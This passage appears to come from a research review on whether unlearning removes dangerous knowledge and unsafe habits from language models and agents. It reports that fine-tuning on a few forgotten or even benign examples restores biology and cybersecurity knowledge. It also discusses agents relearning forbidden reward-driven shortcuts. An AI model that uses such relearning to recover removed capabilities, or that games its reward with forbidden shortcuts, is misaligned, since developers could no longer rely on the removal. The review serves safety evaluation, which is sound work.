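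Newer unlearning methods are still vulnerable to fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested RMU, a common method that disrupts a model's internal activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions, and 30 points for a variant of the method. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already damaged their general abilities. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored far better than seven others in one test of forgetting, but its forgetting also weakened after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

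It is less clear how closely the new training data has to resemble what the model forgot. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few examples of the forgotten material, or of related material, fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Fine-tuning on biology also brought back forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data containing none of the target material could bring it back, and attributes this to syntax. The two results are compatible if the harmless data resembled the forgotten text in form.

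These are all tests of knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar test for a behaviour, writing toxic text. It fine-tunes the repaired model on either 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set and compares the toxicity of its output before and after this fine-tuning. Shi and Wang leave recovery through fine-tuning to future work, so their results don't show whether a forgotten trajectory would return.

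Deeb and Roger's figure may not transfer directly to agents. They found that unlearning can look more robust when a model learned the information in a later round of fine-tuning. Agents often learn to use tools in such a round, as Shi and Wang's did. But an agent that continues to train on the original reward can relearn a rewarded habit, as the control robot did in the previous section.

Their test also needs a change to work for behaviour. It relies on facts that don't help a model guess one another, whereas habits generalise. If a developer removes a forbidden shortcut from 100 tasks, retrains the agent to use it in 80 and finds that it returns in the other 20, the shortcut might have spread from the 80. This test therefore again needs a control agent that never had the habit.

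The experiments by Shi and Wang and by Lin and colleagues used agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Evidence on larger commercial agents could come from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models. A card would be relevant if it named a specific unsafe action that appeared after reinforcement learning, explained how the developer removed it, and gave its rate before and after removal in the situations that used to trigger it. A lower average rate of misbehaviour would not be enough, because the average could fall while that action remained.
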